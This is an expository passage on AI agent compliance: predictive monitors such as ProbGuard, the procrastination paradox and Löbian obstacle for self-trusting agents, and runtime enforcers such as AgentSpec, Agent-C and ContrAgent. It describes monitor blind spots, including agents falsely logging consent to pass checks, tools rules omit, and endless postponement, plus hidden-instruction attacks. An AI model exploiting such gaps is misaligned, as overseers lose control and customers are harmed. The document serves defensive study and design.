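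| View | "He will write" | "He won't write" | "He will or he won't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One history is already actual | True on one history, false on the other | The opposite | True |
| Supervaluations | Neither | Neither | True |
| All such predictions are false | False | False | False |

On the last two views, if the professor could still go either way, it isn't true that he wouldn't write, so actualists can rely only on the probabilities. The shop doesn't have to decide which view is right. Even if a software agent is fully deterministic, a probability based on its record is still the best guide when nobody can work out its next actions.

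### Who brings compliance about, and when

In *Facing the Future* (2001), Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu develop stit logic on trees of possible histories. Each choice an agent makes selects a group of the histories still open. In one standard version, the agent sees to it that φ if φ holds on every history in that group and fails on some other history open at that moment.

Accepting selects the group that contains h1 and h2. So the professor doesn't see to it on Monday that he will write a review, even on h1, where he does write one. He sees to it on Friday, when he writes the review. Likewise, the refund agent doesn't ensure an answer by claiming a case, so the shop shouldn't credit it with an answer at that point.

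John Horty, in *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001), assigns a value to each history. One choice is at least as good as another if, whatever the other agents do, each of its histories is at least as good as each history of the other choice. When single acts are compared this way, the professor may either accept or decline, because accepting can lead to 10 or 0 and declining leads to 5. Comparing strategies gives the possibilists' answer, that he should accept, because "accept, then write" leads only to 10. Neither comparison takes into account how likely he is to write.

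### Monitors that predict violations

Some recent monitors learn from earlier runs how an agent tends to behave and raise an alarm when a later violation looks likely. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system.

A domain expert first chooses some yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state. The system then counts how often the agent moved from one state to another in recorded runs. Together, the states and the estimated probabilities of these moves form a *Markov chain*. The estimate for a move from s to s′ is

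P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k)

where n(s, s′) is the number of times the agent made that move, n(s) is the number of times it left s by any move, and k is the number of moves from s that the expert considers possible. Adding 1 to each count keeps a possible but unobserved move from getting a probability of zero.

Suppose the refund agent has looked up an order and has no approval. In 30 recorded sessions, it asked the supervisor 27 times at this point, paid without approval 3 times and never closed the case. Adding one to each count gives estimated probabilities of 28/33, 4/33 and 1/33. If nothing goes wrong after asking or closing, the probability that the session will comply with A is 29/33, or about 0.88.

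The system intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold θ. At θ = 0.9, it would intervene in every session that reaches this state, even though the agent was about to ask in the large majority of them. At θ = 0.7, it would let all of them continue. For rules with a deadline, like C, Wang and colleagues combine the chain with an automaton that counts down the remaining steps.

They tested the system on the Apollo driving simulator, which doesn't use a language model, in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a breach of a traffic law. An alarm came before every violation. They also measured false alarms on safe runs:

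| Threshold θ | Warning time before the violation | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 seconds | 100% |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold that also produced an alarm on every safe run, so an alarm didn't help distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones. The results at a threshold of 0.3 are more useful, but they include warnings of a hundredth of a second and a third of a second, which are too short to prevent much.

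The other test used a simulated household agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Wang and colleagues compared two interventions. One stopped the agent, and the other added a description of the risk to its prompt and let it continue.

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
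| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

In every hundred runs, stopping at the strictest threshold prevented about 38 unsafe runs but also kept about 49 tasks from being completed. Warning the agent reduced unsafe runs by 65% and preserved 80% of the completed tasks. This was clearly better than stopping at a threshold of 0.3, which left about as many tasks completed but twice as many unsafe runs.

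Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 runs. They calculate that, for the property the monitor checks, it would take between 185 and 1,016 runs to guarantee with 95% confidence that the estimated probability is within 0.1 of the true one. The guarantee would also hold only if the current state contained everything relevant to what the agent does next. If the refund agent skips approval only after a customer has complained twice, and the states don't record complaints, the monitor will underestimate the risk in those sessions. Dantas and colleagues, who cite the 65% reduction in their survey, add that the guarantees of runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short horizons.

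A monitor of this kind applies a probabilistic form of the actualist answer. It evaluates the agent's present position by what the agent would probably do next, so it may intervene even when the agent could still comply. A possibilist monitor would not intervene while the agent could still comply.

The formula for the professor can also guide the choice of threshold. Stopping the agent corresponds to declining, so θ should equal (d − z)/(b − z), where b is now the value of letting a run continue if it stays safe, d the value of stopping it and z the value of a violation. If a shop values a compliant session at 10, a session handed to staff at 5 and an unapproved payment at −40, the threshold should be 0.9. If unapproved payments are easy to recover and the shop values them at only −5, the threshold drops to about 0.67, and the agent with a 0.88 chance of complying may continue.

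A monitor that warns the agent instead of stopping it acts more like the professor's friend. The warning is meant to prevent the violation it predicts. A chain learned from runs without warnings no longer describes the warned agent, and if the agent goes on to ask for approval, nobody can tell from that session whether it would have asked anyway. The shop shouldn't record a violation just because the monitor warned or stopped the agent. An agent stopped after the lookup has not broken A, however likely it was to do so.

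## Agents that count on their own later actions

A supervisor can use the refund agent's record to estimate whether it will finish a case. The agent sometimes has to make a similar judgement about itself, because putting off a task makes sense only if the agent will do it later. An agent can reason carefully about this at every step and still never do the task.

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote up the problem in *The Procrastination Paradox* after a December 2013 workshop held by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. The paradox concerns agents that act on proofs, but the reasoning behind it applies more generally.

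### The button

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that has to press a button, no matter when. At each step it can press or wait. If it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step with the same program. The agent waits if it can prove that it will still press later, and otherwise it presses.

At step 1, the agent reasons as follows:

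1. If I wait now, then at step 2 I will either press or wait again.
2. If I press at step 2, I have done what I was told.
3. If I wait at step 2, I will have proved that I press at some later step.
4. Whatever I prove is true.
5. So if I wait now, I will press at step 2 or later.
6. So I can wait now.

At step 2 the agent is in the same position, so it reasons the same way and waits again. It does so at every step and never presses the button.

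The mistake is in line 4. Lines 1 to 3 follow from the agent's program, and lines 5 and 6 follow from the lines before them. Line 4 fails because each proof relies on the proof at the next step being correct, and the agent never presses the button at any step. The mistake is easy to miss because an agent that acts on proofs presumably believes them. The button agent fails because it predicts that it will succeed, whereas Professor Procrastinate could avoid the worst result by predicting that he would not write his review.

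### Löb's theorem

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences. It is *consistent* if it never proves a contradiction, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. To use line 4, an agent that reasons in a theory T would have to prove, for any sentence A:

if T proves A, then A.

Löb's theorem says that a theory containing basic arithmetic can prove this for a sentence A only if it can already prove A. To see why, suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A", and let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then A". (Logicians can write such self-referring sentences by giving every sentence a code number.) One can then reason within T:

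- Suppose T proves L. A program can check the proof, so T also proves that T proves L. Together, these two results let T prove A, and by the assumption A is then true.
- So if T proves L, then A. This is exactly the sentence L, which means that T has now proved L.
- T can also prove that it has proved L, so it can conclude A.

The argument works for any A, so if T could prove the assumption for every sentence, it could also prove that 0 = 1. An agent that adds line 4 to its theory as a general axiom therefore makes the theory inconsistent.

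An agent that uses a standard theory such as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, cannot take the step in line 4. It finds no proof that it will press later, so it presses at step 1. Fallenstein and Soares see this limitation as ZFC's solution to the paradox.

The limitation is also inconvenient when a machine delegates a search for proofs. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a hypothetical machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in the machine's own theory. The assistant reports a proof of a sentence that would allow the machine to act. The machine can't infer from this report that the sentence is true, so it has to check the whole proof itself, even though it already knows how the check will turn out.

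One could let the machine act whenever it knows that a proof exists. Weaver points out that this doesn't help if the machine has proved only that "either A is true or T proves A", although intuitively that should be enough to act on. Lines 1 to 3 put the button agent in this position, where either it presses at step 2 or it has a proof that it will press later. A rule that always let it act on such knowledge would let it wait forever.

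### An endless series of theories

An agent could try to avoid Löb's theorem by changing theories at each step. T₁ contains the axiom that whatever T₂ proves is true, T₂ contains the same axiom about T₃, and so on, so no theory contains this axiom about itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff constructed an infinite sequence like this in 2013. Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that their theories are consistent but not sound.

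No cleverer construction can avoid this. According to a theorem that Yudkowsky credits to Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong, if each theory in an endless series proves the next one sound, then none of them is sound about the natural numbers. The button example can be used to prove this. Suppose the agent uses theory Tₙ at step n. Tₙ proves that at step n + 1 the agent will either press the button or have a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that it presses later. Because Tₙ also proves Tₙ₊₁ sound, it proves that the agent presses at some step after n. This holds for every n, so the agent always waits, and every theory in the series has proved something false.

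The theories can still be consistent. Each one proves that the agent presses at some step k, but also that it does not press at step 1, at step 2, or at any other particular step. No finite set of these statements is contradictory, but they can all be true only in a *nonstandard model*, which contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. The agent presses only at a step with such a number, which real time never reaches.

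The proof assumes that arithmetic can define the series of theories, which is true of any series that a computer could generate.

### Approving a successor one cannot predict

So far the later agent has had the same program as the earlier one. But a new version often replaces an agent, and the old version can't work out everything the new one will do, especially if the new one is more capable. Fallenstein and Soares, in *Vingean Reflection*, ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, restate the Vingean principle, named after the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, that a theory of trust has to cover successors whose actions the agent can't predict. The agent must then rely on general properties of the successor, such as departing from the safe default only after proving that this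 is at least as good.

The 2014 paper works this out for an agent with a default action and a component that suggests alternatives. Each suggestion must come with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent checks the proof and takes the default if the proof is missing or invalid. For the refund agent, the default could be to pass the case to an employee.

A person can see that this design does at least as well as the default, as long as the proofs are sound. But to approve a successor with the same design, the agent has to make this argument within its own theory, which requires the premise that whatever the successor proves is true. If both use the same theory, Löb's theorem rules this out, and the agent can't justify even a rewrite that leaves its design unchanged. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*. Giving the agent enough trust in its successor's proofs to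 remove the obstacle brings back the procrastination paradox.

### Ways out, and what they cost

The simplest fix is a deadline. Suppose the agent must press the button by step 10, and its program makes it press then, whatever it has proved. At any earlier step, the agent can tell from its program that it will press at step 10, without relying on line 4. It waits nine times and then presses. However, pressing at step 11 now counts as failure, although the original instruction allowed it. The agent also tries only once, and the button might jam at that step.

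Another solution is to limit the chain of trust. Let T₀ be ZFC, let T₁ be T₀ plus trust in T₀, and so on up to T₇. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, which can approve one using T₅. The agent using T₀ has no argument for waiting, so it presses. Logicians call such a chain *well-founded* because every descent through it ends. Fallenstein and Soares find this unsatisfactory because the agent can rewrite itself only seven times. A higher starting number allows more rewrites, but someone has to choose it in advance, and each successor still has to use a weaker theory than its predecessor.

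An endless chain is possible if each theory proves only that the next is consistent. In the series that Fallenstein developed with Paul Christiano, Tₙ consists of ordinary arithmetic and one further axiom:

if n is not the code number of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

A program can check the "if" part for any particular n, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. All these theories are sound if ZFC is consistent.

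Consistency is enough for instructions that say something must never happen. Suppose a successor's theory proved that the agent will never pay without approval, but the agent made such a payment at some step. If a program can compute what happens up to any given step, the theory could also prove that the payment happens, and it would contradict itself. So a consistent theory can prove such a claim only if it is true, and the agent can hand on instruction A, a safety property, through any number of successors. The chain doesn't help with the button, because if the claim that the agent will eventually press it is false, no single step shows this.

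A utility that falls with delay also removes the paradox. If pressing at step 1 is worth 1, at step 2 it is worth 0.99, and so on, the agent presses at once. Discounting also lets the agent use the endless chain of sound theories. Events after a given step can change the discounted total by only a limited amount, so if one action is worse than another, a finite stretch of the future is enough to show it. Fallenstein and Soares use this to let an agent justify an indefinite series of rewrites. But discounting makes the agent care when it presses, which the person who gave the instruction did not. As in learning, the agent may prefer a hasty attempt to a slower one that is more likely to succeed.

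A small chance of failure has a similar effect. If the agent has a 1% chance of breaking down before the next step, waiting succeeds with probability at most 0.99, so pressing now is better. But this reason to act now depends on the agent doubting its later self, so it weakens as the agent becomes more confident in its reliability and disappears if the agent thinks it is perfectly reliable.

Using probabilities instead of proofs isn't enough without such a doubt. Armstrong observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but the paradox still arose in nearly the same form in a probabilistic system by Christiano and colleagues.

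*Reflective oracles* have the same problem. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program consults the oracle. It can answer at random in borderline cases, which prevents contradictions. Let pₙ be the probability the oracle assigns to the agent pressing at step n or later. At step n, the agent must press if pₙ₊₁ is less than 1, and may press or not if it is exactly 1.

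Suppose pₙ were less than 1. Pressing at step n + 1 or later can't be more likely than pressing at step n or later, so pₙ₊₁ would also be less than 1. The agent would then have to press at step n, which would make pₙ equal to 1. So every pₙ must be 1, and the agent is free to wait at every step. The oracle can thus give probability 1 to an event that never happens. Each of its answers is consistent with the next, and there is no last answer to check against whether the agent ever presses the button. Reflective oracles let agents reason about each other without contradiction, but such predictions are no longer guaranteed to be correct. Discounting might restore that guarantee by making very late presses nearly worthless.

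*Logical Induction* (2016) describes a more modest form of self-trust. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them as it computes. Roughly, given that it will later assign a sentence a high probability, it assigns that sentence a high probability now. The exceptions are sentences constructed to defeat it, such as "my later probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". Given that its later probability is exactly 0.5, the inductor assigns this sentence a very low probability, because the sentence would then be false. Given only that its later probability is extremely close to 0.5, it assigns the sentence a probability of about 0.5. This trust is approximate and concerns beliefs, so it doesn't by itself make an agent press a button.

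Weaver suggests weakening the notion of truth that the agent relies on. A sentence is *assertible* if there is a perfect justification for it. Weaver's system allows one to infer from A that A is assertible, but it has no general axiom that whatever is assertible is true, and no rule that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false. It can still prove that all its own theorems are assertible. If the underlying arithmetic is sound, the system never proves a false arithmetical sentence assertible, so an agent that waited only when it had such a proof couldn't wait forever. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) also changes the logic, looking for axioms about knowledge and belief from which Löb's theorem doesn't follow.

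An agent can also trust itself too little. In an example from Demski and colleagues, an agent chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and chooses again. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice is green with probability q, green is worth 10q and red is worth 5(1 − q), so it chooses red if q is less than one third. An agent that expects itself to choose red does so both times and gets $5 instead of $10.

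One of the paper's proofs that an agent will not want to modify itself has to assume that such cases do not arise. Demski and colleagues call it unjustifiable for an agent simply to assume that its own decisions are good, and they look for weaker assumptions.

### When waiting always pays

The button agent makes a mistake, because pressing at step 1 would have fully achieved its goal. In some similar problems, even a perfect reasoner has no best choice. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but requires a fixed amount of upkeep. The agent can tap it once or keep it for another step.

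Suppose the reservoir starts at 2 and doubles each step, and the agent loses 1 per step maintaining it. An agent that taps it after n steps gets 2ⁿ⁺¹ − n, which is 2 at the start and 2,038 after ten steps. Whenever the agent plans to tap it, waiting one more step would yield more. But an agent that always waits never taps the reservoir and keeps losing 1 per step.

Even when the reward is bounded, there may be no best step at which to press. If pressing at step t is worth 1 − (1/2)ᵗ, each later step is worth more, but the agent can get as close to 1 as it likes. Pressing at step 10 is worth about 0.999, so in this case any reasonable stopping rule loses very little.

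Some of the ways out of the original paradox don't work here. With a discount factor of 0.99, the discounted value of a reward that doubles at each step still grows by 98% per step, so waiting still looks better. The discount factor would have to be below 0.5 to change that. A chance of failure may not be enough either. Suppose the agent can repeatedly toss a coin that triples its winnings on heads and wipes them out on tails. Each toss multiplies its expected winnings by 1.5, so an agent that maximises expected winnings never stops. After ten tosses, it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of having anything left.

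A deadline still works for the reservoir, but someone has to choose it, and any choice is arbitrary because a later deadline would have been better.

### The objection that nothing lasts forever

Many people find the paradox hard to take seriously because no real agent has infinitely many steps, and many kinds of reasoning go wrong when applied to infinite cases. If the agent knows that its last step is step 1,000, it can work backwards from there and the paradox disappears.

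One reply is that a person sees at once, even in the infinite case, that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it. A formal account of reasoning that does not yield this conclusion leaves out something that people do correctly, and one should find out what before relying on the account elsewhere. A second reply is that researchers want agents whose successors can trust their own successors without a fixed limit. The paradox matters even if no one ever builds the button, because it shows that the most direct way to build such agents makes them believe false things.

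Other critics doubt that the obstacle matters in practice. Software engineers routinely prove facts about programs, although no general method can do so for every program. Others reply that an agent that modifies itself a billion times needs extreme confidence in each change, and formal proof may be the only way to get it.

The critics are probably right about present agents, which don't choose actions by searching for proofs in set theory. The informal argument is harder to dismiss, because it requires only that the agent trust its later self enough, and it doesn't need an infinite future. An agent that doesn't know which step will be its last can't work backwards from it, even if somebody will eventually switch the agent off.

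### A reply with no deadline

Instruction B, to reply to every request, has no deadline. Suppose the refund service never closes and a difficult request arrives. The agent could reply now, but it has easier cases to handle and expects to reply later. At the next step it has the same reason to wait.

B is a liveness property, so if the agent postpones the reply forever, no single step shows the violation. The same problem arises with the button.

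This can happen without formal proofs. An agent built on a language model could end each session with a note that the next session will answer the customer, and the next session could copy the note instead of answering. The shop won't learn much by asking the agent whether it intends to reply. The agent may sincerely say yes, because its reason for waiting is that it expects to reply later.

Instruction C solves the problem with a deadline, but it also counts harmless late replies as failures. The shop could instead allow each request a fixed number of postponements, say five, and have its software subtract one each time the agent postpones. When none are left, the agent has to reply before it does anything else.

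Limiting the number of postponements for each request prevents an endless chain of them without setting a single time limit for all requests. The agent can use one postponement to wait a week while a parcel is traced, and the shop can allow more postponements for a case that looks difficult when it arrives. However, the agent must not be able to raise the limit itself. Each postponement also needs a definite end, since otherwise the agent could use a single one to wait for an answer from the warehouse that might never come.

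## Enforcing instructions while the agent acts

A limit on how often the agent may postpone a reply works only if software enforces it. The software can do this without changing how the language model chooses what to do. The model only writes text, and an action such as a payment happens only when another program finds a tool call in that text and executes it. A monitor placed between the model and that program can check each call before it takes effect.

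*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026), a paper on agents for military staff work, gives a practical reason to enforce rules while the agent acts. Buyers receive the model as a finished component that its supplier keeps updating, so they can't retrain it to follow their rules, but they do control the connection between the model and their own systems. According to the paper, a single tool call rarely violates a rule by itself, so a monitor has to take earlier calls into account. How often this matters depends on the rules. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), five obligations tested on recorded runs required checking only the current call.

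### One pass through the loop

Each time the model proposes a tool call, the monitor does three things:

1. It adds the call to a copy of the trace.
2. It checks whether the longer trace permanently violates a rule.
3. If not, it lets the tool run and records the result. Otherwise it discards the copy and refuses the call or asks the model for another.

Suppose the refund agent has looked up the order at step 2 and now proposes to pay. The monitor tests the trace "request, lookup, payment". This would move A's automaton from "awaiting approval" to "broken", so the monitor refuses the call. The real trace still ends with the lookup, and the automaton stays in "awaiting approval". In ContrAgent, the system by Xiao and colleagues, the model then receives a short message that names the rule and, where possible, the action the model must take first. Once the supervisor approves, the monitor allows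 the same payment.

The monitor ignores violations that a later action could still repair, because otherwise B would make it block even the lookup. Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, likewise counts a trace as compliant if some continuation satisfies the rules, even one the agent can't bring about.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting the run

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that if a monitor can only watch a run and halt it, the only policies it can enforce are safety properties. According to the lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective*, this is because the monitor has to reject a run based on its prefix alone.

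The reason is easiest to see for runs that end. Halting a run makes its current prefix the complete trace, so halting enforces an instruction only if that prefix complies. This always works for A, because every prefix of a trace that complies with A also complies. The monitor lets the agent work until it proposes a payment without approval, then halts it before it pays.

B is different because a session that ends at step 2 violates it, even if the reply would have come at step 5. A monitor that halts the run at step 2 therefore causes a violation, but a monitor that lets the run continue can't prevent the agent from quitting then.

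If the supervisor hasn't yet approved anything, halting can also violate a version of A written with a plain "until", such as Xiao and colleagues' example refund rule.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A depends on payments, which the monitor can prevent, but C can fail because of a step someone else takes. Suppose a customer's request is followed by a lookup and an approval, and then she writes again. Her new message is the third step after the request, she still has no reply, and no monitor can block the message. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, corrects Schneider's earlier account and extends the analysis to mechanisms that rewrite a program before it runs.

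### Adding actions and holding them back

The monitor can rule out some traces by refusing calls, but it can't make the agent produce any of the others. Suppose that after each request, it refuses every call except a reply. The agent can still do nothing, and the customer then gets no answer.

An attacker can make an agent fail its user without violating any security policy. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes instructions hidden in the data an agent reads that tell it to stop or to avoid all tools. Its system therefore also derives obligations from the user's request and checks the agent's plan against them before the plan runs. In one example, the user wants a new password only if the agent finds a suspicious transaction. Requiring a password change would be wrong, so the obligation is that changing the password must remain possible after the agent has checked the transactions.

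A monitor that is allowed to insert actions can also send the missing reply itself before the session closes, provided it has something to send. A stock letter ("we are looking into your request") satisfies B as written, although the customer learns nothing from it.

Delaying an action can also make an unenforceable rule enforceable. For example, if a rule requires a letter after every payment, the monitor can hold each payment until the agent submits the letter, then release the payment followed by the letter. If the agent never submits the letter, the monitor never releases the payment, so the trace still complies. This doesn't work if the agent needs the payment's transaction number to write the letter. Delaying actions doesn't help with B either, because the customer's request has already arrived.

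### Stopping work to avoid a breach

An agent may also halt itself. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) describes agents that take on new rules while running. At each step, such an agent takes an action it would have taken anyway, if the rules allow one. Otherwise it takes any other action they allow, which may be to wait. If they allow no action, even waiting, it stops.

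An agent complies *weakly* if everything it does apart from stopping obeys the rules, and *strongly* if it also never has to stop. Every agent built this way complies at least weakly.

In their example, a patient's family has told a care robot to leave the room as soon as they enter, and a physician has told it to hold a device whenever asked. If the family comes in just as the physician asks, the robot can't obey both. It stops, which is weak compliance, but the family and the physician would each say it disobeyed. The refund agent would be in the same position if C required a reply now while another rule forbade any letter before the supervisor's decision.

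van Riemsdijk and colleagues prove that every agent complies strongly with rules that only forbid next actions, since it can always wait. A shop with only such rules could have a perfectly compliant agent that does no work. Where rules also require actions, an agent can get into a conflict that it could have avoided, because this design considers only the next step. Looking further ahead would prevent some of these conflicts at a higher computing cost.

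### Three systems and what their rules can express

Rules in Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, consist of a trigger, some checks and a response. All three researchers later worked on ProbGuard, the monitor that predicts violations. In their notation, A could look like this:

```
rule @approval_first
trigger Pay
check !approved
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent is about to pay, the system checks for approval and ends the run if there is none. It can instead ask a person, carry out a fixed action, or have the model reconsider. The language has no temporal operators, so any memory of earlier events has to come from the check *approved*, which is ordinary program code that a person or a language model has to write.

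An AgentSpec rule can also take effect when the agent is about to finish. The shop could write one that checks whether a customer is still waiting and, if so, sends a fixed letter. This would provide the reply that B requires, but Kamath and colleagues point out that AgentSpec gives no formal guarantee of compliance.

Agent-C has a small logical language with predicates such as Before and After. "After a payment, write to the customer about the same order" becomes

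After(pay(order = x), True, write(order = y), x == y).

A program called a solver then looks for a continuation that satisfies all the rules. If the model's weights are public, Agent-C works inside the model's text generation, so it can discard a forbidden call and return to where the call began without processing the whole prompt again. Commercial providers don't give access to this process, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again. After too many failed attempts, it records an error message in place of a call, and the model receives the message at its next turn.

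When the model tries to end the session, Agent-C checks whether the trace is allowed to end there. If the customer still hasn't received her letter, the session ends in an error state. The soundness theorems cover each tool call that Agent-C allows and each run that ends normally, but not runs that end in the error state. Agent-C therefore detects that the letter is missing but doesn't ensure that the customer gets it.

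ContrAgent expresses requirements as temporal formulas over finite traces. If a formula requires an action immediately after a trigger, the system specifies which tool the model must call and refuses everything else until the model calls it. For duties without a deadline, the system relies on a reminder at the end of the session.

| | AgentSpec | Agent-C | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Approval before payment" | Through code in a check | Before | Until |
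| "A letter after each payment" | A check when the agent finishes | After | Eventually |
| "Within three steps" | Through code in a check | Not expressible | Next |
| If the agent never writes the letter | Can send a fixed one | Run ends in an error state | Reminder, then a recorded failure |
| What the design guarantees | No formal guarantee | Allowed calls leave some compliant continuation; runs that end normally comply | A reported violation is real, but the report may come late |

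Agent-C and ContrAgent also differ in how they handle interacting rules. Suppose the agent must write to a customer after paying her and must never write to her after closing her case. It has paid her but hasn't written yet, and it proposes to close the case. Agent-C blocks this action because closing the case would make it impossible to satisfy both rules. ContrAgent checks each rule separately, so it lets the agent close the case and then has to block the letter.

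ContrAgent tests its library of rules for conflicts beforehand, but the test checks only whether some trace satisfies all the rules. An agent that writes before closing the case satisfies both rules, so the test detects no conflict. For the same reason, it would miss the care robot's conflict if both triggers were inside the guarantees.

The solver takes time, though. Agent-C raised the average time for ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds with Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. ContrAgent's checks took a median of about 0.1 milliseconds per call on a customer-service benchmark. The more recent *VIGIL* (2026) also uses a solver but queries it only once per decision, and the solver's answer identifies the call that broke the rule.

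### How AgentSpec and Agent-C performed

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec in three settings. In one, a simulated household agent received dangerous instructions in ten categories, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of them, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In another, a driving system complied with the law in all eight scenarios that had previously led to violations.

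The third test gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The paper's figure of "over 90%" matches these counts if one excludes 58 programs, in two categories, that turned out not to contain the risk. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let a different 58 run because they were harmless.

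The researchers had written the rules by hand from descriptions of these same risks, so the results show what AgentSpec can do when the rule writer knows what to expect. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules from a few examples, its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline. To its 165 ordinary tasks they added 34 in which the customer tries to get something the rules forbid. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the rules:

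| Conformance without Agent-C | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 115 ordinary shop tasks | 93.0% | 91.9% |
| 50 ordinary airline tasks | 70.0% | 71.3% |
| 17 adversarial shop tasks | 23.5% | 70.6% |
| 17 adversarial airline tasks | 47.1% | 78.4% |
| All tasks | 77.4% | 83.7% |

With Agent-C, every figure in the table rises to 100%. Kamath and colleagues also report that task success, counting only tasks in which the agent also followed the rules, rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Pooling their separate results for the ordinary tasks gives lower figures, rising from about 66% to 69% for Claude and from about 61% to 64% for GPT-5. The gain for Claude is still about three points, but the gain for GPT-5 is somewhat smaller than reported.

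In the same experiments, Kamath and colleagues also tested AgentSpec, which they didn't build. Across three open Qwen3 models, average conformance was 38% without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 74% with DynaGuard, a language model that checks each call against a policy in English. In one task, DynaGuard let the agent read out a customer's order before anyone had identified her. Kamath and colleagues attribute AgentSpec's gaps partly to rules that can't refer to the shop's data. However, they wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, for a comparison with their own system.

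### ContrAgent's four benchmarks

Xiao and Liu, two of ContrAgent's three authors, list Sponsio Labs as an affiliation, and the code began as a version of that company's open-source product. Only one of the paper's four benchmarks, SOPBench, tests the system on a live agent. It covers seven customer-service domains and includes both tasks that the written procedures permit and tasks that they forbid. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so these results, published in 2026, also come from a 2025 model.

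| SOPBench, average over domains | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. This strongly supports keeping the check outside the model, since the shop can then change models without losing the protection.

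In a replay of recorded runs, the same rules did less well, catching about 75% of the unsafe runs by 23 models and only 55% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Xiao and colleagues found that the monitor had read the traces almost perfectly, so the violations it missed were ones no rule in the library covered.

The other three benchmarks also use recordings:

- **AgentDojo** tests hidden instructions planted by attackers. Replaying runs by 22 models, ContrAgent reduced successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3%. A version with rules learned from the attacks reached 1.7%, but on those same attacks.
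- **R-Judge** contains 571 agent records, some of them unsafe. When ContrAgent marked a record as unsafe it was right 97% of the time, and it found 87% of the unsafe ones.
- **τ²-bench** is a successor to τ-bench. Depending on the domain, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 25% to 60% of the tasks in all four attempts, but it completed none of them four times without breaking a rule. Most of the violations came from a ban on writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn.

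A replay can show that the monitor would have blocked a call, but not what the agent would have done next. The agent might have asked for approval, given up or found another way to do the same thing.

### What "100%" covers

Agent-C blocks any call that would make its rules impossible to satisfy, so perfect conformance to those rules follows from its theorems. The experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The conformance figure doesn't depend on the small number of adversarial tasks the way an ordinary success rate would, but it applies only to the rules as written and the events in the log.

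If A is written as ¬pay W approve (no payment before the first approval), conformance will be 100% even if one approval covers a whole day of payments, or if the agent can issue store credit through a tool that the rule doesn't mention.

The log can also be inaccurate. To handle policies that require the customer's consent, Kamath and colleagues added a tool that records her approval in the trace and does nothing else. If the agent calls this tool when she hasn't agreed, the monitor finds an approval and allows the next step. In the refund case, the approval should come from the supervisor's own system, which the agent can't write to.

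Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the shop's data while it works. If the supervisor withdraws an approval between the check and the payment, the payment goes out anyway. The shop can prevent this only by having the payment service check the approval when it pays.

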